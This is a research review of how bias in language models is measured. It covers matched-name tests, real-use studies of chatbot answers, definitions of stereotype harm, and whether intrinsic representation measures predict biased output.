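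Hu and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing the activity of neurons. Llama 3.1 had to infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country, and it wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the activity of neurons associated with Asian people corrected about 80% of the mistakes. The researchers argue that the intervention left the model's racial knowledge intact and changed only how the model used it. But they report this result for notes that the model had got wrong, nearly all of them about white patients. Making "Asian" a less likely answer was bound to help with those notes, so the result doesn't show whether the model would still recognise Asian patients.

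A feature's meaning is also a poor predictor of how removing it will affect bias. Tumurchuluun and colleagues examined 139 features from one set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and 123 were obviously related to the social category they had been selected for, such as pronouns or family roles for gender. Yet when they removed features one at a time, bias sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Removal reduced bias in 62.5% of cases with that set, but in only 43.4% with a different set of autoencoders for the same model. A feature that responds to women may support a stereotype or counteract one, so researchers have to remove it and measure the result to find out which.

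## The case for judging harm by real use and its effects on people

A lower bias score after researchers remove a feature does not show that anyone is better off. Some researchers hold that an association in a model, or in its answers to an artificial test, does no harm until it reaches someone. Its effect then depends on who that person is and what they were doing. If a model describes an invented person called Lakisha as loud, a novelist may delete the word, a recruiter may turn down an applicant because of it, and a reader named Lakisha may feel insulted. The description affects nobody if only a researcher's software processes it.

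On this view, researchers should study the requests people really make and the people who read the answers. So far, they know much more about the requests than about the readers.

### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) calls many standard bias tests "trick tests" because they use contrived snippets of text to bring out a link between a group and an attribute. Giskard's *StereoTales*, a dataset of stories written by language models, responds to a similar complaint. Asking a model to complete a sentence or rank two groups shows how it handles a direct question about stereotypes, but not what it writes when nobody asks about them.

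Lum and colleagues tested whether a trick test predicts anything about ordinary use by comparing one with three realistic tasks. The trick test gives a model an opening such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). The realistic tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a persona of an accountant for product designers, and a short paragraph about an accountant for someone learning English. All four used the same 40 jobs, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. The models wrote 30 or 64 texts for each job and realistic task, and the researchers classified each text as about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns.

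In these tests, the model receives a job and supplies a gender, which is the reverse of a description prompt. They are still relevant to descriptions because they check whether a short, artificial test predicts what a model writes at length.

Lum and colleagues calculated three scores, each averaged over the jobs:

neutrality = average of |share male − share female|

skew = average of (share male − share female)

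stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that contradicts it)

A model can look unbiased on one score and extremely biased on another. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 90% of its engineers men and 90% of its nurses women. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, and its skew is 0. If it instead makes every engineer and every nurse a woman, neutrality is 1, skew is −1 and stereotype is 0.

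The researchers tested nine models, but for two of them, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, they could not get the probabilities that the trick test needs. The table shows how closely the trick test's ranking of the other seven matched their ranking on each realistic task. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
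| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and none of the correlations is statistically significant. The model that ranked least biased of the seven on the trick test was not the least biased on any of the nine realistic comparisons. Results on the realistic tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another, with averages ranging from 0.04 between stories and personas to 0.18 between personas and English lessons.

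With only seven models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The models also come from only two families, with three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, so they are less varied than seven unrelated models would be. The results give no reason to trust the trick test as a guide to bias in bedtime stories, but they do not prove that the two are unrelated.

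Noise in the trick test may explain part of the disagreement. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for the Llama 2 models, scores varied more between versions of the trick test than between versions of any one realistic task. But averaging over ten wordings did not improve agreement. Lum and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the study, released in 2024, which measured stereotyping with a different trick test in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

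Lum and colleagues named their approach RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". Their experiment only partly fits that name, because they wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users and did not study whether the stories change what children believe about jobs.

### Replaying real chats under different names

OpenAI has the real requests that outside researchers lack. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used them to study how ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name. ChatGPT can store a name in its Memory feature or in Custom Instructions, a profile the user fills in. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.

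A user's own name can lead to harm in a different way from the name of a person being described. The user reads the answer, usually to a request about something else, such as a recipe or a bug in some code, and suffers directly if the name makes the advice worse. A described person may never see the description and is harmed mainly by what other people come to think of them. The model is also told, when given a user's profile, that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, whereas a description prompt makes the name the whole subject. A model that mostly ignores its users' names could still stereotype the people it describes.

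Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, with personal information removed. A language model helped define 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code, and these covered about 30% of requests. The researchers replayed the first message of each chat under different first names from a set of 350. They left out later messages because a user who received a different first answer might have replied differently.

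GPT-4o then rated the answers in pairs. It was given a request and two answers, but not told which name had prompted which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which of them would get which answer. It rated every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The researchers had to hide the names because when GPT-4o was told who had received each answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they switched the groups.

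Chatbots also give different answers to the same user, so some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. One user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose between the two at random, a quarter of pairs would give a woman the education projects and a man the engineering ones, and another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

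net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If women got the education answer 50% of the time and men 10%, 45% of pairs would fit the stereotype (0.5 × 0.9) and 5% would reverse it (0.5 × 0.1), for a net rate of 40%. ChatGPT's actual mix of answers differed between users called Ashley and Anthony, but the difference vanished when the request asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

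### How often the answers were stereotyped

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in all six models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. These small rates were more than noise, because GPT-4o mini's reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as its ordinary ones across tasks. The rate was also roughly twice as high for names stored in Memory as for names in Custom Instructions.

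Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy, clarity or general quality of answers by gender or race, but the user's name did influence the characters in stories. When GPT-4o compared pairs of stories, one written for a woman and one for a man, it picked the woman's story as more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. This difference is not obviously a harm, since a user named Ashley might welcome a female main character.

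The figures are only as accurate as GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers checked against a diverse group of paid raters. OpenAI could not share the private chats outside the company, so the raters saw answers to requests from two public collections instead.

| Stereotypes about | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white people | 0.75 | 68.0% |
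| Black and white people | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white people | 0.34 | 41.8% |

Agreement on direction is a rough measure because many pairs scored close to zero and could fall on either side by chance. Even so, GPT-4o was a good substitute for human raters on gender and a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic people. GPT-4o generally found less racial than gender stereotyping, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where the model being evaluated might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The low rates for race are therefore less reliable than the rates for gender.

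The researchers also compared four of the models with earlier versions that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage of post-training. When a user asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and told Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer is 11. Over 19 tasks, the finished models had net rates about 3 to 12 times lower than the earlier versions. The researchers chose these tasks partly because they showed bias. GPT-4o again rated the answers, so the rates for both versions would omit any stereotype it failed to recognise.

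The study is much more useful to the argument about real use than a matched-name test on invented prompts, because it shows which stereotypes appear in ordinary work and how rarely they do. It provides less evidence about effects, since only the rater saw two answers side by side. A woman who received the childcare projects would not know that a man might have received the engineering ones, so she could lose something without feeling wronged. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the real-world effects of these differences. Their method also misses any bias that comes from how people write or what they ask about, because it changes only the name.

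### Stories in which the model chooses the names

A much more alarming study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), looked at stories, the task with the most stereotypes in OpenAI's data. The researchers collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Their prompts did not mention race, gender or a name, and they looked at which names the models gave to which characters.

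They wrote prompts for 50 situations in school, at work and in personal relationships, with two versions of each. In one version, the characters had equal power, as when two romantic partners go on a date. In the other, one character had power and one didn't, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

Shieh and colleagues linked names to race mainly through Florida voter records, in which 27 million people had stated their own race. They divided each character among racial groups. Because 74.9% of the Sarahs in the records are white, a character called Sarah added 0.749 to the total for white characters and the rest to other groups. The voter records do not separate Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those groups from the countries of people with Wikipedia pages.

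To measure *omission*, they divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population, using only stories without a power difference. White people made up 71.0% to 84.1% of characters, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the population. The median ratios for other groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work.

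For *subordination*, they compared the two roles in the other stories:

subordination ratio = group's share of characters without power / group's share of characters with power

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. The table gives raw counts for some common names in the school stories, totaled across all five models. The last column is calculated from these counts.

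| Name | Group most associated with the name | Star student | Struggling student | Share of these roles that are "struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 10,925 | 5,939 | 35% |
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 36% |
| Maria | Latino | 364 | 13,580 | 97% |
| Juan | Latino | 12 | 2,213 | 99% |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 84% |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 134 | 100% |
| Priya | Asian | 52 | 21 | 29% |
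| Amari | Black | 1,251 | 2 | 0.2% |

Amari and Priya are exceptions, and all of their star-student stories came from PaLM 2. In stories about work, Priya had the weaker role 490 times and never the stronger one.

The direction of this result is hard to dispute, but the size of the largest ratios means little. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. One more star student named Juan would have halved that ratio. Many of the counts also reflect one model's tendency to repeat a single name.

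The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the examples Shieh and colleagues give, "American" describes the star student, the doctor or the mentor, but not the person who receives help, so a model might make the second character foreign for contrast. That would explain some of the characters named Ahmed and Maria, but hardly those named Jamal, and it would still depend on the model treating Sarah and John as the typical American names.

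To study stereotyping, two of the researchers read a sample of stories and coded recurring themes. In one story by Claude, Maria has just moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class until John tutors her, even though Spanish is her native language. In a story by ChatGPT 4, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who needs help with engineering and English. Shieh and colleagues identify a stereotype of the perpetual foreigner, which treats some Americans as outsiders wherever they were born. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, a study of how a model portrays migrants, cites other work that found a similar mix of under-representation and subordinate roles for people from non-Western countries.

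Someone who asks for many such stories, like a teacher preparing classroom material, would see a pattern that no single story reveals. This is one reason to doubt that harm always depends on a single encounter with a text.

Shieh and colleagues argue that the stories can harm readers through *stereotype threat*, in which a reminder of a stereotype about one's own group impairs performance, for instance on a mathematics test. They point out that the names and pronouns in the stories resemble words that psychologists have used to evoke stereotypes in experiments. But they did not have anyone read the stories, so they are predicting the harm from earlier research on other material.

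### What counts as harm

Researchers must agree on what counts as harm before they can agree on how to test such predictions. If demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves, as Blodgett and colleagues hold, no experiment on readers is needed to show harm. Chien and Danks, in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), count changes in people's beliefs, attitudes and feelings as harms, as well as changes in behavior. Their definition leaves much more to measure, because a reader might come to think less of a group, or of themselves, without acting on it.

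*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Pragmatic harm* is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. *Experiential harm* is the distress that people report when they encounter the stereotype. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, a description may lower a manager's opinion of women without upsetting anyone.

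A model's output can harm someone other than the person who requested it. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of generative AI, a participant called Michelle recalls asking ChatGPT for captions for a youth conference. It produced slang that she thought "would be offensive if a Black youth were reading this". Testing effects only on the people who type the prompts would miss any harm to the conference's audience.

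Strictly requiring evidence of effects can also mean missing real harm. If each story shifts a reader's beliefs very slightly, a short experiment will find nothing, even though the shifts could add up over years and millions of readers. Researchers also cannot ethically use a biased system in real hiring decisions to see what happens. Waiting for proof of lasting effects may mean waiting until they have occurred, but acting sooner requires deciding which of the many differences between groups are worth correcting, which is easy to get wrong.

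### Which errors people find harmful

Wang and colleagues showed how far researchers' assumptions about stereotypes can differ from other people's. They asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with women or men. Only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men, were seen as stereotypes by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. People who agreed that an object was a stereotype often disagreed about why. Some linked women with cats because of the phrase "cat lady", others because men call women "kitten" or because cats seem feminine.

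The researchers then tested the effects of errors in a simulated photo search, not in text. In the main experiment, 600 people viewed a page of search results containing mistakes. Some saw mistakes that reinforced a stereotype, such as ovens wrongly identified in photos of women. Others saw mistakes that reversed it, with ovens identified in photos of men, or neutral mistakes, such as bowls identified in photos of women. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes and labelled images, a task in which bias might affect their behaviour. Wang and colleagues found no significant pragmatic harm after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment had around 200 people in each group and a single short session, so it could have missed small effects. It also did not test for stereotype threat.

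Experiential harm was easier to find. In two further experiments, people rated from 0 to 9 how harmful or upsetting they found different errors. The table shows how much higher they rated errors that reinforce a stereotype. A negative number means they rated those errors lower.

| Participants | Compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neutral errors | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
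| 100 | Errors that reverse the stereotype | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 300 | Neutral errors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 | Errors that reverse the stereotype | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently minded the reinforcing errors more, by up to about one point on a ten-point scale. Each participant rated every kind of error, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

In the larger experiment, men were more upset by errors that reversed a stereotype. This was mainly due to errors about clothing and cosmetics. For example, men disliked seeing lipstick wrongly identified on a man more than on a woman. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give it less weight.

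Their suggestion is reasonable, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to settle what is harmful by asking people. Researchers who discount some reports of distress because the motive is objectionable have already judged which complaints are legitimate. Evidence about readers can show who is upset and by how much, but it cannot replace the normative argument that Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to provide.

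### What readers do with a model's descriptions

At least one study has measured how descriptions written by a language model affect their readers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, 388 of whom read text by GPT-3.5.

Those participants first looked at 24 faces of young white men and women and chose three traits from a list of nine that fit their impression of each person. Earlier raters had scored every trait on a scale from strongly feminine to strongly masculine. The study measured each participant's stereotyping as the difference between the average scores of the traits they chose for men and for women. Every group showed some stereotyping from the start.

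They then judged 24 new faces, each with a description of about 30 words that supposedly came from an AI analysing the photo. GPT-3.5 had actually written each description around three traits the researchers gave it. One group read descriptions that matched gender stereotypes, another read descriptions that reversed them, and a third read neutral ones.

Stereotyped descriptions made participants' choices significantly more stereotyped than before. Reversed descriptions led people to choose more masculine traits for women than for men. In the first of the two experiments with GPT-3.5, the gap in participants' choices averaged 51% of the gap in the stereotyped descriptions and 45% of the gap in the reversed ones. Neutral descriptions removed participants' initial bias in that experiment but not in the next. People were also more reluctant to accept feminine traits for men than masculine traits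 for women.

In the first of these experiments, the descriptions usually contained the exact words on the list of traits, so participants could have just copied them. In the second, GPT-3.5 could paraphrase, and on average it used only about one of the three masculine traits word for word. The results were nearly the same, so participants were responding to the meaning of the descriptions and not just matching words. They may still have been deferring to advice about a stranger without changing their minds about men or women, since anyone who believed that an AI had analysed the photo had some reason to follow its description.

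That possibility would reconcile these results with those of Wang and colleagues. Allan and colleagues measured judgements of a particular person while a description of them was on the screen, whereas Wang and colleagues measured beliefs about a whole gender after people had seen a few mistakes. A description could strongly influence what a reader thinks of one applicant, which may be the effect that matters to that applicant, without detectably changing what the reader thinks of women in general.

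The experiment doesn't show how much harm models do when researchers don't deliberately add stereotypes. Allan and colleagues chose the traits, made them as stereotyped as possible, and paired them with faces, not names. They used only white faces so that race would not complicate the results. To measure the effect of a model's own associations with names, researchers would have to have it describe the same person under two names, show each version to different readers, and compare the readers' decisions.

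## Do descriptions match the model's internal representations?

Researchers also use descriptions as evidence of what a model has encoded. The GlobalBias study, for example, concluded that bias is consistent between a model's representations and its text. Whether that is true depends on what "consistent" means, and researchers have tested at least three different claims.

The most modest claim is about *presence*: a probe can read race or gender from the hidden states at a name. A stronger claim, about *use*, is that the model relies on this information when it describes the person, so editing the information would change the description. A claim about *agreement* is that the models or names that score highest on an internal measure of bias also score highest when bias is measured in the output.

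A model can represent information about a name without using it in a decision. For example, its hidden states can differ between Black- and white-associated names while its mortgage decisions are equal. Even when models do use the information, an internal measure of it may not match their outputs. Suppose ten models all rely on a name's gender when they choose a job for someone, but the measure picks up only part of the information they rely on. Editing that information would change the jobs all ten choose, yet the measure could still rank the models in the wrong order.

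### The early negative result

Most of the dispute has been about agreement. An *intrinsic* measure of bias comes from a model's representations or probabilities, and an *extrinsic* measure comes from its behaviour on a task. The most common intrinsic measure in early work was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the vectors for two sets of words, X and Y, with those for two others, A and B:

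s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

WEAT = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions. In an invented example, A is a set of male words and B is a set of female words. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.40 with A and 0.25 with B, its s is the difference, 0.15. If "nurse" has 0.20 and 0.45, its s is −0.25. A large gap in s between jobs like engineer and jobs like nurse gives a high WEAT score.

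Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts the behavior of systems that use the word vectors. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The two tasks were coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection. To vary the vectors' bias, they removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved the finished vectors closer together or further apart. This gave them hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish.

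They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. WEAT correlated moderately with bias in coreference for word2vec, but not for fastText. For one measure of bias in English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive when they altered the vectors and negative when they altered the training text. In Spanish, they found almost no positive correlation. They advised researchers to test applications directly for bias.

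This result is often cited against internal measures in general, but the experiments differed from asking a model to describe named people. The English tests used general gender words, not first names, and measured fixed vectors, which are much simpler than hidden states that change with the sentence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also noted that both tasks involved classification, and that the relationship might differ for systems that generate text.

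Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found similar problems with BERT and related models, whose vectors do depend on context. Many bias measures for these models were incompatible with one another, and their results depended heavily on the choice of sentence templates, word lists and vectors.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

One reply is that the early studies compared measurements of different things. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models trained to predict people's jobs from their biographies. They measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the models' hidden states. In earlier work with Goldfarb-Tarrant, they had taken this measure on the biographies, and it accounted for 57% of the variation in a measure of unequal predictions for women and men. When they took it on WinoBias, a set of artificial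 sentences about pronouns and jobs, it accounted for only 2.5%.

The hidden states a model produces for a name in a list without context may therefore be a poor guide to what it writes in a reference letter or story. To compare representations with descriptions, researchers should read the hidden states while the model processes the description prompt.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the word2vec and fastText experiment in English with a different correction. One of the original WEAT tests measures whether the vectors link men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference task is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao instead took the WEAT word lists from each task's data, and created 45 sets of vectors with varying amounts of bias.

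| Task | Correlation using words from the task | Correlation using the original word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result overturns the original finding for that task, but the experiment's design favoured that result. Katô and Miyao also used the new lists to adjust the vectors, moving job words towards or away from gendered words, and then checked two measures that both depend on those words. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still performed better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

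They suggest that hate speech is different because a hateful word does not make a whole message hateful. The same is true of descriptions. Whether a model continues "[NAME] is a" with "shy" depends fairly directly on the link between the name and the word, but a long character profile also depends on many other things. Agreement between descriptions and internal representations should therefore be easier to find for short continuations.

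Studies also differ in whether they retrain the model between the two measurements. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises mixed findings, with intrinsic and extrinsic bias only weakly related after further training on a task, but more strongly related when researchers prompt the model or have it summarise text. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same metrics to both kinds of bias and reports that bias in a pretrained model can carry over to prompted tasks. Description prompts also leave the model's weights unchanged, so the findings on prompting are more relevant to them than the older findings.

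Researchers also disagree about what "intrinsic" means. Delobelle and colleagues count tests based on word probabilities as intrinsic measures, but Orgad and Belinkov count them as extrinsic. Under Delobelle and colleagues' broader definition, a study can report that intrinsic and extrinsic bias agree without examining any hidden states.

### Agreement in current models

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. Each model divided 100 points among the types of school and university that a person with a given surname might have attended. The models gave high-status institutions 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for ordinary ones. They then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid who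 were identical except for surname. An elite surname had an effect demonstrably close to zero in five models and gave no consistent advantage in the other three.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The effects on decisions were also nearly all tiny, so there was little variation to predict. The study is about class, and it compares two kinds of output rather than hidden states with output. Still, it shows that a model can strongly associate a surname with status when asked but barely use that association when making decisions.

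Hidden states are even harder to compare between models, because each model has its own vector space. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how 17 models arrange 7,460 single-token first names, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements. The score averaged 0.69 between models in the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, and 0.54 between models from different families. The same distance between two names may therefore mean different things in different models, so it is safer to test agreement across names within one model.

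### Reading gender from first names

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They studied four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3.5.

To find a direction for gender, they took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each word. They swapped the words to create matching sentences, averaged each word's vector over its 6,000 sentences, and subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two averages. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most. This direction, g, accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation. They left names out of the word pairs so that the direction would not be fitted to the names they wanted to study.

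A name's femininity score is the dot product of its vector, n, with this direction:

femininity = n · g

An and colleagues calculated the score for 470 American first names, averaging each name's vector over the same 240 sentences. A simple classifier given only this score identified a name's usual gender 68% to 81% of the time, about as well as one given the whole vector (66% to 77%). When the score was calculated using a random direction instead, accuracy was 47% to 56%. The representations therefore encode gender, though the score captures it imperfectly.

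The researchers also asked each model whether a person with the name is male or female and recorded the probability of "female". In Llama, this probability correlated at 0.87 with the real share of women among people with the name, while the femininity score correlated at only 0.65. In Mistral, the figures were 0.91 and 0.40. The models' answers were more accurate than the femininity score, so the models must use information about gender that the score doesn't capture.

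The score also changes within a text. In "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?", the second "Jody" has a more feminine representation than the first because attention can add information about the job. "Comedian" has the opposite effect. Except in OLMo, strongly gendered names changed less than ambiguous ones. So a name has no single representation to compare with a description. Once a model has written that Jody is a nurse, its later sentences may draw on a more feminine representation of Jody than the one in the prompt.

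### From the femininity score to predicted jobs

An and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts biased behaviour. They took 270 biographies for each of 28 jobs, half about women and half about men, with names and pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the models for the person's job, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. One biography was of a pastor who had written a series of Christian devotional books. Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, but "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete.

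Each job has two coefficients, both calculated across the names. The *bias coefficient* is the correlation between the percentage of people with a name who are women and how often the model gets the job right. The *internal coefficient* is the correlation between the name's femininity score and the average probability of the right job. If the internal measure were reliable, the two coefficients would be similar. The table shows some of the results for Llama.

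| Job | Women's share of the original biographies | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 50% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 37% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Physician | 49% | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 jobs, the coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The agreement is fairly good, but the errors are serious for detecting bias. The internal coefficient largely misses the advantage that women's names have for "nurse" and "journalist", and it suggests a bias towards men for "accountant" and "physician" that hardly appears in the predictions. The mismatch for "professor" is even larger. An and colleagues conclude that the representations partly explain the biased predictions but are not a reliable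 way to detect them.

Some of the false alarms may come from comparing different kinds of output. If a feminine name lowers the probability of "professor" from 0.9 to 0.7, the internal coefficient reflects the change, but the model still answers "professor". This doesn't explain the result for nurses, where the answers vary with the name and the score barely predicts the probability. In that case, the model is probably using information about the names that lies outside the gender direction.

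The internal coefficient is also only partly internal, because calculating it requires the model's output probabilities. An and colleagues did not test race. They also never changed a name's femininity score to see whether the predicted job changed with it, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the information this score measures to predict jobs.

### From training text to output

Another approach is to compare a model's output with its training data instead of examining its hidden states. This is rarely possible, because most developers keep their training data private. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* with OLMo 7B, whose developers have published all of its training data, Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often words such as "she" and "him" appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 jobs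 appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and noted whether each continuation used only male or only female words. They generated over 3 million texts, using 23 prompts, four sampling settings, and two post-trained versions of the model as well as the pretrained one. They measured bias as the distance between the share of women in each job and one half, averaged over all jobs. The average was 0.25 in the training text, equivalent to a 75–25 split, and 0.35 in the pretrained model's output, or 85–15. The model therefore exaggerated the pattern in its data. Discarding texts that mentioned both men and women may account for part of the exaggeration. The choice of prompt and sampling setting explained less than 3% of the variation.

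This is good evidence that associations in training text reach a model's output. They must pass through the weights and hidden states, but the comparison does not show where or in what form. The prompts also gave a job and let the model supply the gender, so a test with names would have to count the words that appear near each name in the training text.

### Written reasoning and answers

Many chatbots can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is also output, so it doesn't directly show a model's internal representations. A name can influence the model without being mentioned in the reasoning.

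*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning and answers of five small open-weight models on BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether the reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was usually positive, but it was below 0.6 for every model and all 11 types of bias.

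The true relationship may be stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased. A wrong answer that came from misreading the question, or that contradicted the stereotype, would count as biased even if the model's reasoning contained no stereotype.

The researchers also inserted reasoning into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning generally improved the answers and biased reasoning made them worse, so the models use the text they are given. Reasoning can therefore affect answers even when the two agree only moderately. Neither result shows whether the written reasoning matches the hidden states.

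### What a description reveals about a representation

When a stereotype appears in a matched-name test as a difference in output probabilities, the last hidden states must also differ, because the model calculates those probabilities from the last hidden state. A difference in sampled text supports the same conclusion when it is too consistent to be chance.

If the pattern holds across many well-matched names, it is also reasonable to say that the model links the trait with the group or with something closely tied to it. The descriptions do not show whether the link is already in the hidden state at the name or arises in later layers. They also do not show that a model with twice as many stereotyped descriptions has encoded a stereotype twice as strongly. That conclusion would require the kind of agreement between descriptions and internal representations that researchers have found only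 in some settings.

We can infer much less about the model's internal representations when a description contains no stereotype. Besides the problems of unrecognised names and small samples, the prompt may not have elicited an association that the model encodes, or later layers may have cancelled or reversed it, as they did for some of the split names in NameTrace.

When asked about Chilean surnames, for example, four of the eight models always replied that a surname was not enough to judge by if they had that option. When they had to divide the 100 points, the same four gave elite surnames more points for high-status institutions than they gave equally rare surnames with no elite associations. Someone who saw only the first set of answers could easily have concluded that these models had not learned the association.

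### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies follows the same names and traits from hidden states to finished descriptions. An and colleagues measured representations and probabilities but did not intervene. Nayeem and Rafiei did intervene, but they compared whole names with split ones and had the model choose between people instead of describing them. A fuller experiment would use an open-weight model, a few hundred names per group matched on the characteristics that can confound such tests, and a list of traits fixed in advance:

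1. Find a direction for each trait, such as shyness, from texts that contain no names. For every name, measure the hidden states along it at each layer, both at the name's last token and at the end of the prompt.
2. At the end of the same prompt, record the probability of "shy" and its synonyms.
3. Sample many descriptions from that prompt and count how often they present the person as shy.
4. Edit the hidden states of one group's names so that their average position along the direction matches the other group's. Then repeat the second and third steps.

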